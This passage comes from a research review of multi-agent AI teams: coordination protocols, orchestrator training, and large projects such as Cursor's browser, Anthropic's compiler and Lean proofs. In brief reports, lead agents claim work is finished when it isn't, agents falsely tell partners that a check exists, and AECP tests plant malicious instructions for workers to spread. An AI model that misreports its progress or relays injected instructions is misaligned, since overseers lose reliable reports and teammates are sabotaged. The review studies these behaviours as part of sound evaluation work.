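Yang and colleagues tested Co-Coder on 10 small projects from the DevEval benchmark and 18 larger ones from CodeProjectEval, whose reference programs average about 2,400 lines. All the agents used GPT-5-mini, and every method started from the same blueprint. One baseline gave each file to a separate agent, without grouping or scheduling. Another used the agent teams in Claude Code. Each table cell gives the average share of tests passed, the time and the cost.

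| Method | DevEval | CodeProjectEval |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 56.8%, 800 s, $0.25 | 20.1%, 2,756 s, $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 57.7%, 806 s, $0.36 | 23.3%, 1,771 s, $1.65 |
| Claude Code agent teams | 54.1%, 536 s, $0.23 | 16.3%, 680 s, $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 68.1%, 442 s, $0.18 | 34.1%, 1,315 s, $0.67 |

Co-Coder passed more tests than the single agent, in about half the time and for less money, so its better result did not come from a larger budget.

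The division of work may not explain all of Co-Coder's gains either. On four DevEval projects, Co-Coder put every file into one group, so a single agent wrote all the code. It still took about a sixth less time and cost about a fifth less than the single-agent baseline on those projects. The repair rounds could be one reason, as Yang and colleagues describe them only as part of Co-Coder. They also didn't test the grouping and the scheduler separately.

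The Claude Code result is weak evidence about agent teams. On a project called tinydb, its teams passed an average of 67.3 of 204 tests over three runs, with a standard deviation of 95.2, so one run must have passed 202 tests and the other two none. Several other projects show the same pattern. Claude Code was also running another company's model through a proxy, so some of these failures may have had little to do with coordination.

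Co-Coder mostly avoids the need for agents to coordinate, rather than making coordination more efficient. Its lead over the single agent was larger on projects with more dependencies per file (a correlation of 0.65 over 16 projects), where a careless split does the most damage. But if almost every file depends on almost every other, Co-Coder forms one group and a single agent does all the work. The projects had between 1 and 11 groups, and the experiment didn't vary the number of agents on any one project, so it can't show where adding agents stops helping.

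### Records instead of messages

Dividing a connected program among agents always leaves some links between their parts. *AECP* (Xue, Wang et al., 2026) estimated the share of tokens that agents use on those links when they handle them in ordinary messages. It used a language model to label the logs of teams that built 104 Python libraries. Repeated exploration took 26.8 percent of the tokens, and rework after incompatible decisions at module boundaries took 22.2 percent. A lone agent also reads some code twice, so not all of the repeated exploration is coordination overhead.

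Under the Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol (AECP), agents can't send each other messages. They can only file structured records, called artifacts, which the harness acts on.

A Knowledge Artifact contains a finding, the file or function it applies to and, optionally, a short test to confirm it. If the test fails, the harness rejects the artifact. In the web shop, the pricing agent might record that the database stores amounts in cents. When the checkout agent opens a file that the artifact covers, the harness adds the finding to the text the agent receives. It adds at most five findings of 280 characters each per opened file, so agents have little extra to read.

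A Contract Artifact describes a module's interface. The harness uses it to generate stubs, which are placeholder functions that other agents can import before the real code exists. When the owner submits the module, the harness checks the code against the contract without running the code.

```python
# Stub that the harness generates from the contract
def apply_discount(total: float, percent: float) -> float:
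    raise NotImplementedError

# Rejected: a parameter has a different name
def apply_discount(total: float, rate: float) -> float:
    return total * (1 - rate)

# Accepted, although it expects 0.10 instead of 10
def apply_discount(total: float, percent: float) -> float:
    return total * (1 - percent)
```

After a rejection, the owner must correct the code or revise the contract. If it revises the contract, the harness prevents every agent that uses the function from finishing until that agent has read the new version. The harness leaves each agent responsible for adapting its code correctly.

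These rules address two of the causes of failure in CooperBench: agents ignoring what a partner told them and not doing what they promised. The rules help less when no agent records the decision that matters. The check also covers only the form of an interface. It doesn't compare default values, for example, so it would have accepted the wrong default for `case_sensitive` that caused the failure in the Jinja2 example.

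### Results with three workers

Xue and colleagues tested AECP with five models on three benchmarks, in which agents build a Python library from a written description. Teams had a leader and three workers. All the teams working on a task received the same plan and the same assignment of modules, so the comparison isolates the way they coordinated. In one baseline the workers sent free-form messages, and in another they worked in isolation while a manager merged their code. These are the shares of tests passed on the Doc2Repo benchmark by four of the models:

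| Model | One agent | Free messages | Manager merges | AECP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 52% | 68% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 51% | 54% | 42% | 57% |

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, a single agent passed 47.1 percent of the tests and AECP teams passed 52.1 percent. The reported gains imply that teams with a manager passed about 48 percent and teams that messaged freely passed about 41 percent, which is worse than a single agent. With Opus 4.8, the strongest single agent in the table, AECP brought no gain on Doc2Repo, and its three-point gain on another benchmark was about as large as the variation between runs.

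AECP reduces the extra tokens that coordination requires but does not eliminate them. With Opus 4.6 on the 104 libraries, a single agent used 6.4 million tokens per library, a team with a manager 12.3 million and an AECP team 8.0 million. AECP therefore removed about three quarters of the extra tokens that the manager's team used. Part of this reduction came from letting the workers share one workspace, a change that Xue and colleagues introduced in the same step as the Knowledge Artifacts. Teams with free messages used slightly fewer tokens than AECP teams, 7.4 million, but produced much worse programs.

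Across all settings, AECP used 46 percent more tokens than one agent, so this was not an equal-budget comparison. Xue and colleagues argue that a larger budget would not have helped the single agent, because it stopped on its own before reaching its limit in 97 percent of runs. But a harness could have used the extra tokens for a second attempt or a fresh review of the code, as other studies have done.

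They also let the leader choose the number of workers for each of the 104 libraries. It chose one worker for 39 of them, two for 17, three for 45 and more than three for only 3. For libraries of this size, it rarely found enough separate work for a fourth worker. The average time was 639 seconds, compared with 786 when the leader always used three workers, and the average score was the same.

Removing messages also blocked one route for sabotage. In 20 test cases, Xue and colleagues gave one worker malicious instructions to pass on. The instructions reached other workers in 19 cases when agents could send messages, and in none under AECP. They didn't test whether instructions hidden in artifacts or in the shared code would spread.

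### Training an orchestrator

Both remedies leave the model unchanged, but developers can also train it by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that, among the commercial systems it covered, only Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had disclosed training its orchestrator this way.

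Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a method that trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents fixed. If both changed at once, developers couldn't tell from a failed attempt whether the orchestrator had divided the work badly or a subagent had done its part badly.

The score for an attempt has three parts:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, measures the quality of the result. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because otherwise it tends to end up doing everything itself. That creates an incentive to start subagents needlessly, so r_finish rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only r_perf counts by the end.

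Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps in each attempt. For each stage, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps. If it divides the same 52 subagent steps more evenly, into 17, 17 and 18, the stage counts as 19. This measure is close to the critical path in Co-Coder's formula, but it has no term for communication. An orchestrator trained this way learns to finish sooner, but not necessarily to use fewer tokens.

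On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6 percent alone and 78.4 percent with a swarm. Much of that gain may come from keeping context windows from filling up, because a single agent that discarded its history whenever its window got too full scored 74.9 percent, only 3.5 points below the swarm. On WideSearch, which asks for many facts at once, the swarm raised the score from 72.7 to 79.0 and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. *Kimi K2.5* doesn't compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one on these benchmarks, so it's unclear how much training contributed to the swarm's gains.

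The swarm tests covered searching, downloading, reading and writing long documents, and none involved programming. In such tasks, subagents seldom change anything that another subagent depends on. The single agent did not receive the swarm's total budget. According to the survey, the swarm could have up to 100 subagents, and Kimi's help page *Agent Swarm* now lists a maximum of 300. These are product limits, and Moonshot's report does not give results by number of subagents.

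Running more subagents at once doesn't guarantee more speed. Of the orchestrators tested in *SwarmBench*, Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. The difference depended on how well the orchestrator avoided waiting and repeated work.

### Training a whole team

Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools with defined inputs and outputs, as an orchestrator treats its subagents, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of peers, each made up of four copies of one small model with no leader or roles. Every agent received the same reward if any of them found the answer, and the reward was reduced by up to a quarter if the team used a lot of tokens.

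In one task, each agent held a number and the team had to produce the full sorted list. Teams of four trained with a shared reward succeeded 93 percent of the time. Teams trained to imitate successful attempts managed 35 percent, and teams whose agents earned a reward only for their own correct answers managed 13 percent. Many of the individually rewarded agents learned to wait for the others' numbers and never send their own, much like the o3 agents that held back facts in the simulated company. The agents with a shared reward mostly learned to broadcast their number once, early on, and then listen.

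The skill partly carried over to larger teams. With eight agents, the trained teams succeeded more than 20 times as often as the imitators, but with 16 every method performed poorly. Jha and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model in which each piece of information reaches a given agent with probability q, so the agent receives everything from its N − 1 teammates with probability q^(N−1). With q at 0.95, this is 86 percent in a team of four and 46 percent in a team of 16. Training can raise q, but a task in which one agent needs information from every other agent still gets harder as the team grows.

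In the other task, each agent searched its own copy of a maze for an exit. The experiment compared each communicating team with an equal number of agents trained to work alone, which had the same amount of training and the same token allowance. Six communicating agents beat six independent ones by about seven percentage points. Teams that could communicate also explored the same rooms about half as often as teams trained without messages. Larger groups of independent agents nearly always found the exit too, so communication had little room to improve the results.

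The models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, each result comes from a single training run, and neither task involved code. Khatua and colleagues suggested that coding agents could learn to coordinate if training rewarded success on CooperBench. Such training would test whether agents can also learn to keep commitments about edits their partners can't see, which is harder than passing on a number.

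### Epoch AI's forecast and shared context

In August 2025, Epoch AI forecast that models would learn teamwork in training. In support, it compared hand-written instructions for teams with "let's think step by step", a phrase users once added to their prompts to get better answers, until training made it unnecessary. The prompt for Anthropic's research product fixed how many agents to start for a given kind of question. A trained model could decide this from the task and learn not to start 50 agents for a simple one. Epoch AI expected announcements of such training within a year or two, and Moonshot published its method less than six months after the forecast.

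Epoch AI forecasts large gains only on tasks that divide into parts without much shared context. It calls it an open problem how many tasks are like this, but believes that most economically relevant ones are, partly because agents can occasionally share what the others need. In CooperBench, however, letting agents send messages didn't help with features that touched the same code. Training may teach a model to recognise such work and give it to one agent, which would save tokens and prevent errors but wouldn't let more agents work together.

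## Large projects: a browser, a compiler and a machine-checked proof

Most of the experiments so far used tasks that one agent could at least attempt. During 2026, several companies put teams of agents on jobs that would take people months or years. Cursor built a web browser. Anthropic built a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Anthropic and Axiom Math also produced Lean proofs of two famous theorems. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form that software can verify.

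| Project | Agents at once | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | hundreds, about 2,000 at the peak | about a week for most of the work | over 1 million |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 16 | two weeks | 100,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, on the Prove2Me platform | dozens | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, repeated with a larger team | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | about 1.9 million |
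| Classification of finite simple groups | dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million |

Line counts are a poor measure of how much a team achieved. The two Fermat proofs establish the same theorem, but one is seven times as long as the other.

### A browser team without a leader

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, started the browser, called FastRender, as a side project in November 2025. He described it in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 and at greater length in *Towards self-driving codebases* a month later.

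Lin first asked a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to plan a browser engine, the part that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen, and kept telling it to continue. The agent wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of what it was doing and declared success far too early. Newer OpenAI models did better, and one agent built a simple browser without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Lin judged that a complete browser would take one agent far too long. He wanted to know whether ten times the computation would produce ten times the useful output.

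His first team had no leader. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To prevent two agents from claiming the same task, each had to lock the file before changing it. But agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents produced only as much as two or three would have, and spent most of their time waiting.

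Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the locked file acts like the sequential part of a job in Amdahl's law. If each agent works for six minutes and then holds the lock for four, one agent alone completes a cycle every ten minutes, while a team can complete at most one every four. A team of any size can therefore do at most 2.5 times the work of one agent. These times are invented, but they match the output that Lin observed.

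Lin then tried optimistic concurrency control, which needs no locks. Any agent can read the file at any time, but if another agent has altered the file since, its change fails and it has to reread the file and retry. This reduced the waiting but revealed that agents were avoiding difficult tasks in favor of small, safe changes, and that none of them took responsibility for a whole feature. They could work for long periods without improving the browser. The agents in charge of overnight computing jobs in *Worse Together* similarly left it to others to decide which jobs to cut.

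### Planners and isolated workers

Lin next gave the agents separate roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor took charge of carrying it out and started workers for individual tasks, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether another was necessary. This solved many of the coordination problems, but a round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and agents that had gone in a wrong direction often couldn't correct themselves until the next round.

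So Lin dropped the separate planner and let the executor plan as it went. This gave one agent too many jobs, because it also had to explore the code, start workers, review and merge their changes, and decide when the project was complete. It began to pause at random, do the workers' tasks itself and announce that it had finished when it hadn't, much like the lead agents in Claude Code's agent teams.

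In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the entire project and writes no code. When part of the project is large enough to need its own plan, the planner starts a subplanner to take responsibility for it, and subplanners can start further subplanners. Each worker takes a single task, has its own copy of the repository, and communicates with no other agent while working. When a worker finishes, it writes one report that includes its concerns and findings, and the harness delivers the report to the planner that requested the task.

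With the tree, no single context window has to hold the whole project. If each planner manages ten agents, 1,000 workers need 100 planners, with ten planners above those and one root, and each planner reads reports from only ten agents. Cursor's ratio was similar in a live run that Lin demonstrated in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), an interview with the software developer Simon Willison. Nine planners had 111 tasks in progress, or about 12 each. They worked only on CSS, the language that describes how web pages look, while other machines handled other parts of the browser.

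Isolating agents from each other causes problems when their parts of the project depend on each other. One agent needed a JavaScript engine before the agents building it had finished. It couldn't ask them when the engine would be ready, so it added an existing one, QuickJS, which gave the browser two JavaScript engines. It left a note that someone should replace QuickJS later.

### Errors accepted for speed

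At its peak, the system added about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) to the repository per hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. To keep up this rate if each commit had to compile and pass its tests before the next was added, the system would have to finish those checks within 3.6 seconds.

Lin at first required every commit to be fully correct. A typo or a changed function could then halt the system, and many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. He therefore allowed small errors and relied on other agents to repair them soon. Lin says the error rate stayed small and constant, though he gives no figure. He recommends that an agent regularly take a copy of the code and correct it before release. He also removed an integrator agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

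Temporary errors are tolerable if something reveals them. FastRender's agents wrote in Rust, whose compiler rejects many mismatches between parts of a program, such as a call with the wrong number of inputs. But a compiler would not catch the web shop's confusion of 10 and 0.10, and such an error could stay in the code until a test covers it.

Lin told Willison that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak and that he believed they made thousands of commits per hour. The repository held nearly 30,000 commits at the time, which averages fewer than 180 an hour over a week, so a rate of even 1,000 an hour can't have lasted long. Lin also said that most commits had no merge conflicts, and he credited the planners with keeping the tasks apart, but he published no count of the conflicts.

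Hardware also limited the team. Each machine ran about 300 agents, and once Lin had limited their memory use, the disk became the bottleneck because hundreds of agents were compiling the same large program at once. Git and Cargo, Rust's build tool, also use locks that make one agent wait for another. In a later run, the agents split the program into many self-contained packages. They spent much less time waiting for compilation, and Lin reports that throughput rose to several times its earlier level. Splitting a program into modules can therefore speed up a team even when its agents have no trouble agreeing with each other.

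### Whether the browser worked

Cursor's announcement met with scepticism because the browser's repository was failing its automated checks and had no build instructions. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison followed them and got a working browser window, as he reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a short post named after Lin's. Google's home page had badly styled buttons with a huge plus sign near them, and some quotation marks on Willison's site displayed incorrectly, but both pages were legible and looked mostly correct. In the demonstration a few days later, GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN were slow but usable. JavaScript was off because agents had disabled it while they worked on the engine.

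This shows that the program was a real browser, though a few pages aren't enough to tell how much of the web it displays correctly. In February, Lin responded to the criticism by saying that Cursor had never intended the browser for outside use and had expected imperfections.

Another doubt concerned Cursor's description of the browser as built from scratch. The agents had included Taffy, an existing library that works out where the elements of a page go, a central task of a browser engine. Lin blamed his instructions for not specifying which libraries were off limits, and listing them in a later run corrected the problem. He also blamed the instructions for the design of the first version, which the agents could not have extended into a full browser. Instructions are a plausible cause in both cases, but Lin is an engineer whose main interest is the harness, so he has some reason to look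 for faults outside it.

Lin's question about ten times the useful output remains open. He reports that the system's token use grows in proportion to its size, but token use is weak evidence of how much the agents achieve. He does not compare how well the browser worked after the same amount of time with 20, 200 and 2,000 agents.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had more success with a team of equals. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler without an orchestrator and without sending each other messages. Each agent chose its own next task, usually the most obvious remaining problem.

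The agents claimed tasks through Git. To work on "if" statements, for example, an agent created a text file called `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt` and sent it to the shared repository. Git accepts changes only from an agent whose copy is up to date, so if two agents tried to claim the same task, Git rejected the later claim. The rejected agent then updated its copy, found the other agent's file and chose another task. After finishing a task, an agent merged the others' changes with its own, sent in the result and deleted the file. The harness then started a new session with an empty context window.

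Carlini's team of agents was almost as large as the one that failed at Cursor, and it also used locks. The important difference is probably that each lock blocked less work. Cursor's agents all waited for one file, whereas a lock on "if" statements only stopped Carlini's other agents from working on "if" statements. His agents also had a steady supply of well-defined tasks, since every failing test in the compiler's test suites was one.

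A few agents had special jobs. One merged duplicate code, because the others often wrote functions that already existed. Another worked on the compiler's speed, and others on the efficiency of the compiled programs, the overall design and the documentation. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini says the agents could resolve them.

### What the compiler cost

The team used nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, for just under $20,000.

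| | Per session | Per line of the finished compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | about $10 | about $0.20 |
| Input tokens | about 1 million | about 20,000 |
| Output tokens | about 70,000 | about 1,400 |

If a line of code is about ten tokens long, less than 1 percent of the output ended up in the compiler. The rest was reasoning, commands, notes, tests and code that agents later replaced.

Much of this is not coordination overhead, because a lone agent working through 2,000 sessions in a row would also have had to find its way around the project from notes and progress files in each new session. The team clearly saved time. One agent would have needed 32 weeks to do what sixteen agents did in two, or somewhat less because it would have had no conflicts to resolve.

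The harness also saved tokens and time by letting agents run a random sample of 1 or 10 percent of the tests instead of the whole suite. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when it had broken something, but different agents had different samples. With 16 independent samples of 10 percent, the team would run about 81 percent of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

### Dividing the Linux kernel

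The agents could easily divide the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing. Once the compiler passed 99 percent of the tests, each agent chose a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and worked on getting it to compile. The agents then moved on to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

The kernel is a single program, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Having 16 agents didn't help, because they no longer had 16 different tasks to work on.

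Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test harness compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the agent could switch some of the selected files to GCC and try again.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler gets 20 of them wrong. An agent that compiles 50 random files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC will have, on average, one bad file among the 50. If the kernel fails, the agent switches half of the 50 to GCC. If the kernel then works, the bad file is in the half that was switched; otherwise it is in the other half. About six steps reduce 50 files to one. An agent that started with a different 50 will probably find a different file and fix a different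 bug. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

The team could work in parallel again with the same model and the same number of agents. However, a person had to see why the agents were stuck and redesign the test, and the solution depended on a finished compiler that already did the same job. Teams building something new usually lack such a reference, but teams rewriting an existing system often have one. For example, developers rewriting the web shop's checkout page could use the old page to check that each rewritten part still produces the right total.

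### Where the compiler stopped improving

The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, along with several large open-source programs and the game Doom. It still relied on GCC for one early step in starting Linux on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, because the agents' own version of that code came to more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The compiler's assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, still had bugs. The compiled programs ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

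Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting code that did this, a stricter rule than Cursor's. With 16 agents instead of hundreds, a queue for checking delays work much less. Even so, Carlini tried hard to remove several of the remaining limitations but largely failed, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

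Earlier attempts support that conclusion. Carlini had tried the same project with every model in the Claude 4 series. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Using more Opus 4.5 agents might not have fixed this, although Carlini did not report trying different team sizes.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with dozens of agents

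Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof like this means writing out every step in Lean, including those a human reader would fill in, along with much of the earlier mathematics the proof depends on.

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formalisation. Several initial attempts had failed. The agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Those attempts still contributed about 7 percent of the final proof's lines, excluding automatically generated filler.

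The effort succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform for shared work on formal proofs. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, describes the key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements connected by Lean proofs. Each statement is a separate task called a card. An agent can prove a card directly or split it into smaller statements, which become new cards. Any agent can look up which unproved cards are ready to work on, so none has to remember the whole project. Agents can also search the cards' plain-language descriptions for results to reuse.

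Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it doesn't detect when an agent is trying to prove something false. Agents therefore usually checked each other's statements before starting work on them, and caught several false ones early. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, gives examples. On the third day, an agent dropped its planned proof after another agent pointed out a mistake in it. One agent had estimated that a lemma, or intermediate result, would take a few days, but on the fourth day another agent noticed that it depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months.

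The agents were bad at estimating how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks to prove the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they proved the last part that evening. A planner that divides work by such estimates could easily give some agents far too much and others almost nothing. Prove2Me mostly avoids this problem because agents take new cards as they finish old ones.

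Over 11 days, dozens of agents wrote about 6 billion output tokens and proved 30,300 theorems. The final proof uses 29,500 of them, which works out to roughly 200,000 output tokens per theorem used. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who led the effort, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, but people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the main theorem. The agents also adapted 106 files from earlier formalisation projects.

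Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a community effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. He compiled the code himself and ran the standard checker on it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Buzzard notes in *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that the agents followed a 1995 exposition rather than the more modern proof he has been formalising. Mathematicians had therefore already broken the argument into named theorems, which gave the agents a good first division of the work.

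### Why proofs suit large teams

In Lean, an agent can use a statement before anyone has proved it. The word `sorry` marks a missing proof:

```lean
-- One agent still has to prove this
theorem step (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n := by
  sorry

-- Another agent can already use it
theorem goal (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n + 1 :=
  Nat.le_succ_of_le (step n)
```

The agent working on `goal` needs only the statement of `step`. Any proof of `step` that Lean accepts will do, because nothing in `goal` depends on how `step` is proved. The signature of an ordinary function such as `apply_discount` guarantees much less. A Lean statement must include everything that other proofs may rely on, so if two agents finish their parts on contradictory assumptions, the checker will detect it.

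Prove2Me extends this separation to the files by storing statements apart from their proofs. Each proof therefore compiles independently, and agents seldom need to edit the same file. This avoids much of the waiting for compilation that slowed Cursor's agents.

The checker also makes trust between agents less important. In CooperBench, agents relied on a partner's false report that a check was in place. In a formal proof, Lean checks whether a step is complete, regardless of what an agent reports.

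Shared definitions remain a weak point, because if one is subtly wrong, agents can prove many correct theorems about the wrong object, and that work may be useless for the final result. Lean also accepts proofs however long and repetitive they are. Anthropic's 13 million lines are more than five times the length of Mathlib, the main community library of formal mathematics, and Anthropic acknowledges that the code isn't yet in a form suitable for Mathlib. In ordinary software, somebody would have to maintain the duplicate code.

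### A thousand agents on the same theorem

Two months later, Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), the agents received 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the earlier agents had proved.

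Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, on its own small virtual machine. Earlier, when the agents shared a single machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. This limit of about 100 agents comes from the hardware and doesn't measure how many agents can coordinate. Cursor ran about 300 agents on each of its machines, probably with different computers and less demanding software.

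Agents on separate machines need another way to share information. They had a common Git repository, where a grader checked finished proofs, and a Postgres database, in which they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded completed work. An agent could claim a task with a command like this:

```sql
UPDATE tasks
SET owner = 'agent-417'
WHERE id = 52 AND owner IS NULL;
```

If two agents send this command for the same task at the same moment, the database processes one command first. The second command then changes nothing because the task already has an owner, and the agent that sent it learns that it has to choose another task. The database also uses a lock, but it holds the lock for a fraction of a second and always releases it. At Cursor, language models had to take and release the lock themselves, and they often got it wrong.

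One agent was the lead, and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask it about unclear tasks. It prescribed no further structure. The harness reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to continue. A lead that had to read 999 detailed reports would quickly fill its context window. With a database, helpers can look up each other's results directly, and the lead can check the project's state with a short query.

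### What the two Fermat runs can't separate

| | Prove2Me run | 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days (264 hours) | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Output tokens per hour | about 23 million | about 70 million |
| Model | comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, with occasional human guidance | Git, a database and a lead agent |
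| Supplied at the start | the theorem to prove | 60 statements, definitions and 47 proved lemmas |

The larger team finished about nine times as fast because it needed a third as many output tokens and produced them three times as fast. Team size probably had little to do with the smaller number of tokens. A better model, the 47 supplied lemmas and the ready-made list of milestones could all have reduced the work. The lemmas could have saved a great deal of it if they included some of the hardest.

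Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model generates text up to 30 percent faster than Fable 5.1, so the added agents may not explain all of the increase in production speed. If "dozens" means about 50 agents, the team became 20 times as large while its token output per hour only tripled. Many of the 1,000 agents may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean to compile or for a task they could start. Some waiting is to be expected in a proof, because the last theorems depend on almost everything before them.

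The larger team may not have been expensive for what it did. At the list price of $40 per million output tokens, 2 billion output tokens would cost about $80,000, or $80 per agent, not counting input tokens. The output of the Prove2Me run would cost three times as much at the same price.

### Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups

In October 2026, between Anthropic's two announcements, Axiom Math formalised an even longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

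People played a larger part in this project than in Anthropic's. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 31 contributors, and the agents began with a blueprint of the statements to prove. The published proof contained mistakes, so the agents couldn't follow the blueprint blindly. Most of the mistakes were minor, such as typing errors, but 34 required a noteworthy departure from the published argument. In one case the team had to find a way around a faulty step. An error in a plan can mislead every agent that works from it. Lean's checker exposed such errors in this project, but a team that builds ordinary software from a faulty specification may discover the problem only when somebody uses the program.

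### How far to trust these projects

All these accounts come from companies that sell AI models or products based on them, or hope to. How much this matters depends on what outsiders can check. Anyone with enough computing power can run Lean on the proofs, so nobody has to trust Anthropic or Axiom about the results. The compiler's source code is also public, and people can try it on their own programs. For the browser, the best outside evidence is Willison's test of a few pages. In every project, claims about how the teams worked, such as few merge conflicts or a stable error rate, are harder to check.

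None of the projects ran a single agent on the same budget for comparison. Lin's early attempts with one agent come closest, but they used earlier models and a simpler harness, and he stopped them long before they approached the trillions of tokens the team used. The omission is understandable, because a proper control for the compiler could take one agent more than half a year, and its model would be out of date by then. But without such controls, nobody can tell how many of the tokens went into coordination.

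The companies also had an incentive to publish the attempts that worked. Cursor's and Anthropic's accounts are most informative where they describe failures, because the task stayed the same while the design changed. Twenty agents sharing one locked file got almost nothing done on a browser, but hundreds later worked on it together under a different design. Agents that had lost track of the Fermat proof completed it once they had a shared graph. Even these comparisons are loose, because the developers were also improving their prompts and sometimes changing models.

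Hundreds of agents built a working browser, and that one success is enough to refute a low fixed limit on team size. The large projects are also compatible with the losses measured in small experiments. CooperBench gave two agents features that involved the same code, while most of the effort in the large projects went into making sure that agents rarely had to work on the same code. The individual tasks in these projects were often small enough for one agent to complete, and a single agent would also be the better choice for such tasks according to the saturation threshold.

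Nearly all the projects also started from an empty repository and a goal that experts had already specified in detail, in web standards, compiler test suites or published mathematics. Lin mentions one exception, in which agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed early automated checks but still needed careful human review.

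A direct test of team size would give the same job to 10, 100 and 1,000 agents with the same model, tools and starting material, and repeat each run several times. The Fermat set-up would suit this test well, because a grader can already count how many of the 60 statements a team has proved at any point. At current prices, one series of runs could cost several hundred thousand dollars.

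## Practice: vendor guidance and studies of developers who run several agents

Most developers work on smaller projects than a browser or a formal proof and have no budget for a thousand agents. Much of the advice they get comes from companies that sell agents, including Anthropic and Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. These companies generally earn more when customers use more tokens, so their advice to use fewer agents is more credible than their advice to use more.

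### Anthropic's advice to start with one agent

In its guide for developers, Anthropic recommends using several agents only for parallel work, crowded context windows and specialised jobs. It warns that in other cases the overhead of coordination usually outweighs the benefits. It has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then find that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well.

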